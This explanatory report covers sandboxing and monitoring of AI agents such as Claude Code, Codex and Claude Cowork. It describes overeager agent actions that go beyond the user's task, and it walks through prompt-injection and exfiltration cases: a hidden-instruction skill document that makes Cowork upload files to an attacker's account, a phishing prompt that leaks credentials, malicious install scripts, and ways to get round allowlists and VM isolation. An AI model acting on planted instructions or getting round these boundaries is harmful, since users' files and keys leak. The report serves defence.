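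Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts became more frequent. An outgoing email is easier to judge than a command, because the user can check the recipient and the text. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to ask before sending an email but not before searching the mailbox.

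Text has to be inspected before the model reads it. Anthropic notes that once a planted instruction has led to a leak, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company accepts the delay and inspects tool results as they arrive, using classifiers that can be small, fast models separate from the one doing the task. In the coding test, such checks cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but the rate for Claude Mythos 5 fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded when it combined these checks with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended reasoning on and 15 with it off.

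ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits the ways data can leave, without relying on a classifier to recognise the attack. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, a change Willison (2026) welcomed. The mode restricts the web features covered earlier and disables deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and write actions where these conflict with its protections, and ChatGPT's finance and shopping features stop working. When the mode reached personal accounts, Help Net Security reported that connectors using synced data remained available, so a user could still total receipts from a synced source.

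In workplaces with centrally managed accounts, administrators decide which apps and actions to leave on, so two employees with the same setting may have different routes by which data can leave. The mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, so someone who usually works with private mail could leave it on except when a question needs the live web. The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, though, so details saved from earlier conversations may still be available in the unprotected chat.

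## Claude Code and Codex on a developer's computer

A connector can do only what its access token permits, but a coding agent on a laptop usually starts without such a limit. In both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the model runs on the provider's servers, while the harness edits files and runs shell commands on the developer's machine. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that without a sandbox Codex has all of its user's permissions, which is the ambient authority described earlier.

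On a developer's laptop, a coding agent can read much more than source code. SSH keys, which log the developer in to servers without a password, are ordinary files in the home folder, and so are many cloud credentials. An agent running the tests for a receipt-sorting program can read all of these.

### Asking the user

Claude Code's first defence was to ask the user for permission. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to change them, use the network or run most shell commands. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user was a developer, who could read shell commands and already installed packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

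Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of it, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Anthropic's observation that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts is stronger evidence. Neither finding measures the share of harmful commands that users approved, which is needed to judge the prompts as a defence.

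Experienced users approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the run as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic doubts this oversight will remain enough, because drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

Even an attentive user sees only the text of a command, and a harmless-looking one like "run the tests" executes whatever the project's test files contain. Letting the model read files freely also carries risk. Once it has read a key, the key is part of its input, and a later tool call can send it elsewhere. The harness also sends everything the model reads to the provider, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change this.

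### Automatic approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier rather than the user decides most of these requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of *overeager* actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would stop 83 and let 17 through. It would also block about 40 of the 9,900 harmless actions. Those 40 blocks would bother the user much less than thousands of permission prompts, but the 17 missed actions could include deleting a folder. The true proportion of overeager actions varies with the model and the task, so the example shows only how the two rates combine.

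The 17% rate covers cases where the model exceeds its task without any attacker. It is consistent with the test of planted instructions, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode.

A classifier can check hundreds of commands without the fatigue that affects a person. But it only predicts what an action will do, and nothing limits the action once it is approved. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

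OpenAI combines sandboxing and approvals for its own staff. Under its published settings, employees can't switch the sandbox off, and an automatic reviewer handles approvals so that routine work continues and riskier actions stop. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* and judged Codex's safety design the most complete. It had fixed policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, had only limits on cost and on the number of steps. The comparison doesn't measure how well each agent withstands attack.

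### How the operating system confines a command

With a sandbox, the harness starts each command with reduced access, and every program the command launches inherits the same limits. The operating system then checks what the running program tries to open, regardless of the command's text or why the model wrote it.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile that lists what a command may read, what it may change and where it may connect, then starts the command under that profile. When the command tries to open a file, the kernel checks the request against the profile and either allows it or returns an error. To change the limits for the next command, the harness only has to write a new profile.

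On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which builds a private view of the machine for each command. In this view, the command can write to the project folder but can only read most of the rest. Bubblewrap also gives the command its own network, with no connection to the real one. An optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A command that can reach the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, can in effect control the whole computer, for example.

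A command without network access couldn't download anything, so Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach the network through a proxy that runs on the laptop outside the sandbox. The commands can connect only to this proxy, which checks the requested site's name against lists of allowed and blocked domains. Programs that don't support proxies, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed site.

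Windows had no built-in sandboxing method that suited Codex. Before OpenAI built its own sandbox, Wiesen recounts, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. The new design uses the *process token*, a record attached to each running program that identifies its account and privileges. (It is unrelated to a model's tokens or the access tokens of online services.) Codex creates an identity that belongs to no person and lets it write in the project folder, but not in the protected folders inside it. Codex then runs the command with a *write-restricted* token, which makes Windows check every write twice. The account must have permission to write, and so must at least one identity on a short list that includes the one Codex created. A write to the developer's photo folder would normally pass the first check but fail the second.

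Blocking network access was harder. An early version set environment variables that directed programs to a dead address, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Windows Firewall can block those connections, but it can't apply a rule to the invented identity, and a rule for the developer's account would have cut off the developer too. Codex therefore creates two extra accounts, one of which the firewall keeps offline, and runs commands under one or the other. Creating them requires an administrator's approval during set-up.

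OpenAI's set-up program gives these accounts read access to the developer's personal folder, because ordinary development work fails without it. By default, Windows stops one user from reading another's personal folder, which could have protected the developer's secrets.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the sandbox allows reading outside the project because compilers and other tools rely on libraries and settings scattered around the machine. Restricting it to the project's files would break many normal tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that files containing API keys may remain readable as a result. Anthropic's current documentation describes the same tradeoff in Claude Code's sandbox.

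| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's workspace profile |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on | On |
| Writing | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace |
| Protected inside the writable area | Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files, Git's hooks and configuration | The folders that hold Git's data and Codex's settings |
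| Reading | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Broad, within the user's own permissions |
| Network | No domains allowed at first; a new domain needs approval | Off |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows | Write-restricted tokens and a firewall |

The protected files matter because editing them can change the rules for later commands. If a sandboxed command could edit Claude Code's settings, for example, it could give later commands more permissions or add a program that the harness runs outside the sandbox.

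The products differ mainly in their defaults (first row). A developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing relies on prompts, or on the classifier in auto mode, while a Codex user has a boundary from the first command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, and it applies only to people who have turned the sandbox on. Fewer prompts still help security if users give the remaining ones more thought, but the figure doesn't show whether they do.

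Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Blocking a folder in the sandbox settings therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening files there, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) have the user's full access. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work and recommends isolating the whole Claude Code process.

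When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to run it again outside, because some legitimate tools don't work under the restrictions. Depending on the mode, the user or the classifier decides. Anthropic warns that if the user has already created a rule allowing the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A careless approval can therefore remove the sandbox's protection, which was meant to limit the harm from such approvals. A strict setting turns these retries off, although commands that the user has listed as exceptions still run outside.

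### Installing a package

Suppose the receipts program needs a package that extracts text from PDFs. The agent finds one and runs the install command. Many package managers let a package run its own script during installation, and this package's script searches for SSH keys.

With the network closed, the installation normally fails because the package manager can't reach the registry. If a copy of the package is already on the laptop, the script may run and open the key file, which both default profiles allow, but its attempt to send the key fails. The key could still leave the laptop another way, because anything the script prints returns to the model as the command's output. In Claude Code, the web-fetching tool could then send it onward if the permission rules allowed the request. OpenAI limits this route for its own staff by having Codex fetch web pages only from OpenAI's cache.

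But the developer needs network access to install the package. In Claude Code, the command waits inside the sandbox while the user decides whether to allow access to the registry. Answering "yes" allows it for the rest of the session, and another option allows it permanently. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the sites the command needs, the classifier reviews the list with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. The shorter permission is safer, but the malicious script runs while it is in effect.

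The script can now read the key and reach an outside address. Allowing only the registry prevents a direct upload to the attacker's server. But GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that the package registries and similar services on its recommended list could be used to send data out, and GitLab leaves that list off by default. Anthropic gives the same warning about GitHub. Anthropic's proxy also relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden site as one to an allowed site. Organisations that need a stricter check can use their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

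Once a command has network access, the reliable protection is to keep it from reading the secret. Claude Code lets the user block individual credential files and variables, but its built-in list is empty, so a file the user forgets to add stays readable. Another setting blocks the home folder and other places that hold personal files while leaving the project readable. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder and have the proxy insert the real key when the request goes to an approved site. Codex users can write their own profiles with different file and network limits.

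Network limits are still necessary when reads are blocked. Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because a command with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access. OpenAI cautions that programs outside the sandbox may later run files that a command changed inside it, so closing the network again after the installation doesn't remove all the risk.

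### Settings that took effect before trust

A sandbox around commands can't help if the harness itself runs hostile code before prompting the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which allowed this.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review a proposed change, and the project contained a settings file that defined a hook. When the developer opened the folder, Claude Code read the settings during start-up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The attack relied on ordinary software following a configuration file, so it needed no planted instruction and no mistake by the model.

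Anthropic fixed all three cases by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even though both happen on the user's own machine.

The fix makes the trust prompt more important. A user who accepts it without looking can still activate a hostile hook, and hooks run outside the command sandbox. Claude Code now limits some of what a project can change after the user accepts. For example, a project's settings can't turn off the sandbox's file limits. But according to Anthropic's documentation, until a recent version they could override a user's choice to forbid retries outside the sandbox. A project's instruction files don't run code themselves, but they carry a related risk because they influence the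 model.

### When the user pastes the attack

The phishing exercise of February 2026 shows why approval doesn't help when the approver has been fooled. Cloud credentials leaked in 24 of 25 runs, so the attack's success wasn't a fluke of one run. But all the runs used the same prompt, so we can't infer much from this rate about how often phishing works in general.

Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have protected the credentials, either a file boundary around them or a network rule that blocked the upload whatever the user intended.

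Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have provided only part of this. A sandboxed command could still have read the credentials. The upload would have needed access to a new domain, which Claude Code in its ordinary mode would have asked the employee to approve. Someone who had just pasted the prompt at a colleague's request might well have said yes. With the strict allowlist on, the proxy blocks unknown domains without asking. Codex's workspace profile blocks a command's network access unless someone grants it, so the outcome there would depend on whether the user had granted it.

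The researchers created another risk by sharing the working prompt in the company's Slack. After someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, they added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Sandboxes that are missing or fail to start

All these controls work only when a sandbox is running. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 users, 35 had never tried one and seven had stopped using one. Of the 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

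Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it slow or difficult to share files with the sandbox. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Since 59 of the 68 participants used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, the results may partly reflect that default. Turning the sandbox on by default would give one to people who had never considered using it.

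Even when a user turns the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required program is missing or the platform doesn't support it. This can happen on an ordinary machine, because recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, restrict a feature that bubblewrap needs. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead, and recommends it to organisations that require sandboxing. Anthropic also suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file outside the permitted folders. Typing the command directly into Claude Code's shell prompt is not a reliable test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

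GitLab has the same problem with agents on its *runners*, the machines that run a project's automated jobs. It uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. If the software is missing or lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs without it, and GitLab writes a warning to the job's log. None of the administrator's network rules then apply. A warning is poor protection for an automated job because people may not see the log until the job is finished.

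GitLab therefore offers a setting that makes the job fail when the sandbox can't start, and individual projects can't turn it off. But the check looks for a program by name, and a project that supplies its own system image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation for those projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab advises administrators to restrict the network outside the job, for instance with a firewall on the runner.

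If an agent has access to valuable keys, stopping work when the sandbox fails is much safer than running without limits and without anyone noticing. Stopping is inconvenient, though, and a small team may prefer to keep its jobs running.

### Sandboxing in place or in a virtual machine

OpenAI chose to restrict commands where they run instead of moving them to a separate environment. A developer's laptop often contains years of adjustments, and OpenAI points out that reproducing them in a container takes work and that some tasks depend on programs outside the container. The complaints in Prasakis's survey suggest that this effort puts people off.

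The same reasoning shaped the Windows version. Wiesen acknowledged that Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, offered much stronger isolation, but rejected it because Codex had to work on the developer's actual files with the developer's actual tools, and because Windows Sandbox isn't available on the Home edition of Windows. Wiesen also rejected AppContainer, a built-in sandbox for apps whose needs are known in advance, because a coding agent may run almost any program.

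Prasakis prefers a virtual machine, which keeps hostile code away from the laptop's kernel. Cloud companies rely on this kind of isolation to run customers' code. To show that stronger isolation can be convenient, Prasakis also built SideKernel, a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs that opens the current folder automatically. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, while three other products passed 12. Because Prasakis designed both the tests and SideKernel, the scores are better evidence that convenient designs exist than that SideKernel is the best of them.

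A virtual machine can also enclose all of Claude Code, so that the same boundary confines its file tools, local MCP servers and hooks as well as its shell commands. Anthropic says that anyone who switches off the permission prompts entirely should always run Claude Code in a virtual machine, a container, or a version of its sandbox that encloses the whole program. It considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest of these.

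Sandboxing the agent directly on the laptop is a reasonable compromise for a developer who supervises it and needs the laptop's own tools, provided the agent can't read secrets and the sandbox has actually started. A virtual machine is easier to justify when nobody is watching the agent, or when the person watching can't understand its commands. Anthropic gave the second reason for running Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, since most Cowork users are office workers.

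## Claude Cowork in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork applies the methods of Anthropic's coding agent to office work. The user picks a folder and describes a job, such as totalling the receipts in it. Claude opens the files, writes and runs the programs it needs, and saves a spreadsheet in the same folder. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a preview for Macs appeared on 12 January 2026, and the general release for macOS and Windows followed on 9 April. Until July, Cowork worked on the user's computer and ran code in a virtual machine there. Anthropic has since moved most new tasks to its servers, but companies that had already installed the desktop version can still run tasks locally.

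### Why office workers got a stronger boundary

Claude Code's permission prompts suit developers, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90% of Cowork's use isn't software development, and that business operations and content creation make up about half.

Anthropic's example of a command these users can't judge is a single line that finds and deletes every temporary file under a folder. Whether the line is safe depends on where the search starts and which file names match its pattern. A small change to the pattern would delete the receipts too, and most office workers would find both versions equally cryptic.

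Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be absolute and always on when approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't meet that standard, since Claude can ask to run a command outside it. In Cowork's first version, no program outside the virtual machine could make exceptions. The drawback was that Cowork had to start a full virtual machine, which takes much longer than starting a command in Claude Code's sandbox.

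The user still makes one important security decision when choosing which folder to share. Most people find this easier to judge than a shell command, but a bad choice exposes everything in the folder for the whole task.

### What the virtual machine can reach

Cowork uses the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running processes. According to Anthropic's account of May 2026, the only parts of the host it could access were the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

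Cowork mounts the selected folder instead of copying it, so Claude's changes go straight to the files on disk, as Anthropic's *Security and data handling* explains for the government version. Cowork has three mount modes to limit the damage these changes can cause.

| Mode | What Claude can do with the receipts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open them and add up the totals, but save the spreadsheet elsewhere | The contents may leak |
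| Read-write without deletion | Also add the spreadsheet to the folder and edit files | The contents may leak, and a bad edit may ruin a file |
| Read-write | Also remove duplicates | The contents may leak, and Claude may delete the only copy |

Read-only access is enough to total the receipts. If Claude can edit files, a ban on deletion protects them less than it seems to, because Claude can still erase their contents. No access mode prevents a leak, since Claude has to read the receipts to total them.

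The limit to one folder also depends on how the software handles *symbolic links*, file system entries that redirect to another location. Suppose the receipts folder contains a link called "archive" that leads to the folder with the user's cloud keys. If the software checks only the written path, it allows a request for a file in "archive" because the path starts with the receipts folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens a key file.

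The software therefore has to resolve the link before checking the real location. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes this order for checking folders against the list that a company allows its employees to attach. The same check catches paths that leave an approved folder by referring to its parent.

In July 2026, the firm Accomplish AI reported a more serious gap on Macs. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine and relied on the Linux system inside to hide everything except the connected folders from ordinary accounts. An agent that exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel could gain administrator access inside the virtual machine, then read or change any file the user could, including SSH keys. Accomplish estimated that 500,000 people were running Cowork this way.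 It recommended sharing only the connected folders, so that an attacker who took over the virtual machine could reach no other files on the Mac.

Anthropic closed the report without a fix. Cowork's move to the cloud avoids the problem, but The Hacker News noted that people who ran Cowork locally were still exposed. Anthropic had written in May that two of the virtual machine's six isolation mechanisms would hold even if the agent became administrator inside it. If Accomplish is right, the mechanism that limited the agent to connected folders was not one of those two. Apple's hypervisor worked as intended, but Anthropic had configured it to share far more than the task needed.

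### Moving the agent loop and local tools out

The *agent loop* is the part of the harness that passes requests between the model and its tools. In Cowork's first version, it ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. If the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why.

Anthropic therefore moved the loop out to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that when the virtual machine is down, Claude can still use its file and web tools, while shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable. Anthropic made a similar change in the agents it hosts for developers. If a container dies, the harness treats it as a failed tool call and can start another container.

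Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. This is largely convincing, since that code is the least predictable part of the system. But Claude's file and web-fetching tools now also run on the host, and only permission checks in the desktop app keep the file tools inside the connected folders. If those checks have a bug, the hypervisor won't protect the user's other files. The order of the link check also matters more here, because a program on the host that follows a link reaches the host's own files.

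Exceptions also became possible again in the government version, where the file tools need the user's approval to read or write outside the attached folders. An office worker can judge a request to open a tax return much better than a request to run a shell command. But a tired or deceived user can still approve a request they should refuse, which couldn't happen in the first version because it had no way to approve such access.

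Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine too. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to run on the host anyway because they communicated with programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats a local server like any other software the user chooses to install.

This second move exposed more than the first. A user might add a local server that looks up payments in an accounting program. If that server is malicious, it can reach little beyond the connected folder and the approved addresses when it runs inside the virtual machine, but on the host it has the user's full access. Companies can disable local servers on the computers they manage, but someone with a personal laptop has to decide alone whether to trust the software.

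| Part | First version | After the move to the host | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | User's computer | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and code | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | The same temporary sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine, where possible | User's computer | User's computer, through the desktop app |
| The user's files | Mounted folder | Mounted folder for code; the desktop app's checks for file tools | Through the desktop app, from connected folders |

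### Files that left through an approved address

Two days after the first preview, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed the file leak mentioned earlier, which required no escape from the virtual machine. In its demonstration, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a document found online that appears to be a *skill*, a set of reusable instructions for a kind of task. The added document contains hidden text and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

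When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, Claude follows the hidden text and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account, without Cowork asking the user to approve anything. The estimate contains financial details and partial social security numbers.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest type of model. In a second test with a different document, Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist planted instructions better, uploaded customer records in the same way. The two tests don't measure how often such an attack would work, but they show that choosing the stronger model was not a sufficient defence.

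Cowork's network proxy blocked most addresses but had to allow Anthropic's API, which Cowork and other programs use to access Claude. Any Anthropic customer can also upload files to that address, so the theft and Claude's normal requests had the same destination. They differed mainly in the key attached to each request, which determined whose account received the data, but the proxy checked the destination and did not check the key.

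Anthropic's servers couldn't detect the theft either. The file came from another person's laptop, but it arrived with a valid key, like any customer's upload.

On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine in response. The fix adds a second proxy inside the machine, which intercepts and reads requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token. If Claude attaches the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request before the file leaves the laptop. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

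Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request's origin can be identified. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program.

Anthropic lists the flaw among the risks it missed, but PromptArmor says that Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai's chat before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't mention Rehberger. If PromptArmor's version is right, Anthropic released Cowork with a known flaw that now exposed whole folders on a disk, not just files uploaded to a chat. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and gains from alarming findings, though Anthropic confirms how the attack worked.

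PromptArmor also objected that Anthropic at the time told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops. Anthropic also asked users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison considered unfair to people who don't program. Someone who can't judge a shell command is unlikely to notice that one of many uploads uses the wrong key.

### An allowlist as a grant of permissions

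After the leak, Anthropic concluded that its egress allowlist, the list of addresses the sandbox may contact, was better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations, which is how it had thought of the list before. Approving an address permits every function the service offers there, including ones the agent never needs. Anthropic had approved the API so that Claude could answer questions, but this also permitted uploads to strangers' accounts.

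A company that reviews its list in this way would ask what someone with their own account could do at each address. Pluto Security, a firm that reviewed Cowork, found that Team and Enterprise plans approve GitHub and two package registries by default. Anyone with a GitHub account can store files there, so an attacker could in principle use their own GitHub key the way the Anthropic key was used in January.

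Anthropic could fix the leak neatly because it controls both the API and the tokens. To do the same for GitHub, a proxy would have to know which accounts belong to the user and which requests upload data. It is simpler to remove GitHub from the list of allowed addresses when the task doesn't need it. Adding up receipts, for example, requires neither GitHub nor new packages, but a company that sets one list for all its staff will usually have someone who needs both.

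In the government version, the list covers shell commands, package installations and the web-fetching tool, and the app checks it again whenever a page redirects to another address. It doesn't cover connectors or web search. Pluto Security raised a concern that web search also bypasses the list in the commercial version, since a search query can contain private data. By default, the government version reduces this risk by showing the user the exact query and asking for approval.

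Other companies' filters have similar weaknesses. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let data out through an approved server.

### What company monitoring cannot see

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on their employees' computers, which monitors what programs do and warns the security team about suspicious behaviour. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why EDR software couldn't monitor what happened inside it.

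The isolation itself is the cause, because the virtual machine appears to EDR software on the laptop as a single process, and the software can't inspect the programs running inside it. During a leak like the one in January, the software could at most have recorded that the virtual machine was contacting Anthropic, which happens in every session.

Anthropic's main remedy is to let administrators export a log of events, which it says includes prompts, the model's responses, tool use and errors. A security team can use the log to reconstruct much of what happened, but only afterwards, and Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. The log also comes from Cowork itself, whereas EDR software observes a program from outside and doesn't rely on the program's own records. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that the export is available only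 on Team and Enterprise plans.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* warned that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, through which companies retrieve records of how their employees use Claude. The current version says that the Compliance API captures this activity.

Companies on the Enterprise plan can now also have their own server inspect every prompt and tool result while Claude is working, and block any of them before it reaches the model (Anthropic, *Inference hooks*, 2026). Such a server might have caught the hidden text in PromptArmor's document. It might have missed the stolen file, because a shell command can upload a file without its contents entering the model's input. The company would still need a network rule to stop the upload.

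Moving the agent loop to the host may have restored some visibility, since EDR software can observe the file tools there, but shell commands remain hidden. Anthropic advises companies that must monitor every endpoint to consider this gap before they introduce Cowork.

### From the laptop to the cloud

In July 2026 Anthropic began offering Cowork sessions that run on its servers. It said this was for convenience, since a task can continue after the user closes the laptop. In September it began merging Cowork with the ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that since 6 October all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run in the cloud, with no setting to keep them on the user's computer. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a switch for running tasks locally, which isn't available to people who have the merged version.

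The move also changes the security boundary. In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code share a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code inside can't change the proxy's settings or bypass it. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and the tokens it holds expire within hours.

If the receipts are on the laptop, the session requests them through the desktop app, which must be open. The app checks each request against the user's permissions and provides files only from connected folders. Unlike in the local version on a Mac, an agent that took over the cloud sandbox would not find the user's whole disk there. It could still request any file in the connected folders, so the choice of folders matters as much as before.

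Users give up some control in return. Work that used to run on their own computers now runs on Anthropic's, and EDR software can't observe a cloud session. Cloud tasks can also draw on what Claude remembers from the user's chats, which local sessions don't use. A planted instruction may therefore reach personal details that were never in the receipts folder.

Anthropic directs people to Claude Code in the desktop app if they want new tasks to stay on their computers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so an office worker who switches to it for privacy may still have to judge whether shell commands are safe to run.

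## API keys and live services: Docker Sandboxes and Replit

Keeping keys out of a sandbox makes the sandbox simpler and the agent inside it safer, but many jobs require keys. A coding agent uses one key to pay for its model and often another to publish code on GitHub. An agent that maintains a live website may also log in to its database.

Giving an agent an API key creates two dangers. Someone may copy the key and use it from another computer until the owner revokes it. The agent may also do damage with the key, through a mistake or a planted instruction, even if nobody copies it. Hiding the key from the agent, as connectors do, makes copying much harder but does little to stop the agent from misusing it.

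### What happens to a copied key

A thief may need less than a minute to find and try a leaked key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 copies of ordinary server software on public registries, each containing decoy keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In the first round of 100 copies, bots tried half of the AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes.

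The thieves waited longer to use the OpenAI keys. Bots checked that the keys worked and then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone ran more than 18 million tokens through a single key in under a day and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves hold working keys until they find a buyer. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody ran any tokens through the restricted keys.

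One stolen key can also lead to others. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret and used it to log in to a cloud account. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, where organisations store secrets.

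A key deleted from a project's code can still be found in the project's history, which keeps old versions. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested an attack agent on a simulated project with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including one that had been deleted in the next saved version after it was added.

Giving a key a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless to whoever emptied the OpenAI account a month later. It would not have stopped the bots that used AWS keys within a minute, or the agent that needed five minutes, so the owner still has to keep the key out of the attacker's reach.

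A coding agent can make that harder. Docker, which makes container software, describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious package looked for an AI coding agent on the victim's computer. The package started the agent with its permission checks switched off and had it search for secrets.

### How a credential proxy works

A *credential proxy* is a program outside the sandbox that adds the real key to approved requests, so that the agent never holds it. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex in small virtual machines, includes one. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how it works. Suppose the agent needs to send a request to its model:

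1. The developer stores the model provider's key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds a placeholder, "proxy-managed", where it would otherwise find the key.
3. The agent sends its request with the placeholder in a header, a labelled line at the start of the request that tells the service who is asking.
4. The proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination belongs to a service for which the developer has supplied a key.
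5. If it does, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

If a planted instruction makes the agent send its "key" to a stranger, the stranger receives only the placeholder. The agent can also print its settings or save them in a file without revealing anything useful.

The proxy uses a *kit*, a packaged configuration for an agent, to match addresses to services. Docker supplies kits for common agents, and third parties can write their own. When a developer first runs a third-party kit in the format that requires approval, Docker asks whether the kit may use a particular key at the addresses it lists, and saves the answer in a file on the host. In an automated run, nobody can answer, so Docker withholds the key unless the developer approved it earlier. Kits in Docker's oldest format don't need this approval.

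Docker documents other exceptions. If a developer logs in to a service from inside a third-party kit's sandbox, the real token ends up in the virtual machine. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker saves keys in an ordinary file on the host, and any program that can read the file can copy them. By default, every new sandbox can use a stored key, although the developer can limit the key to one sandbox.

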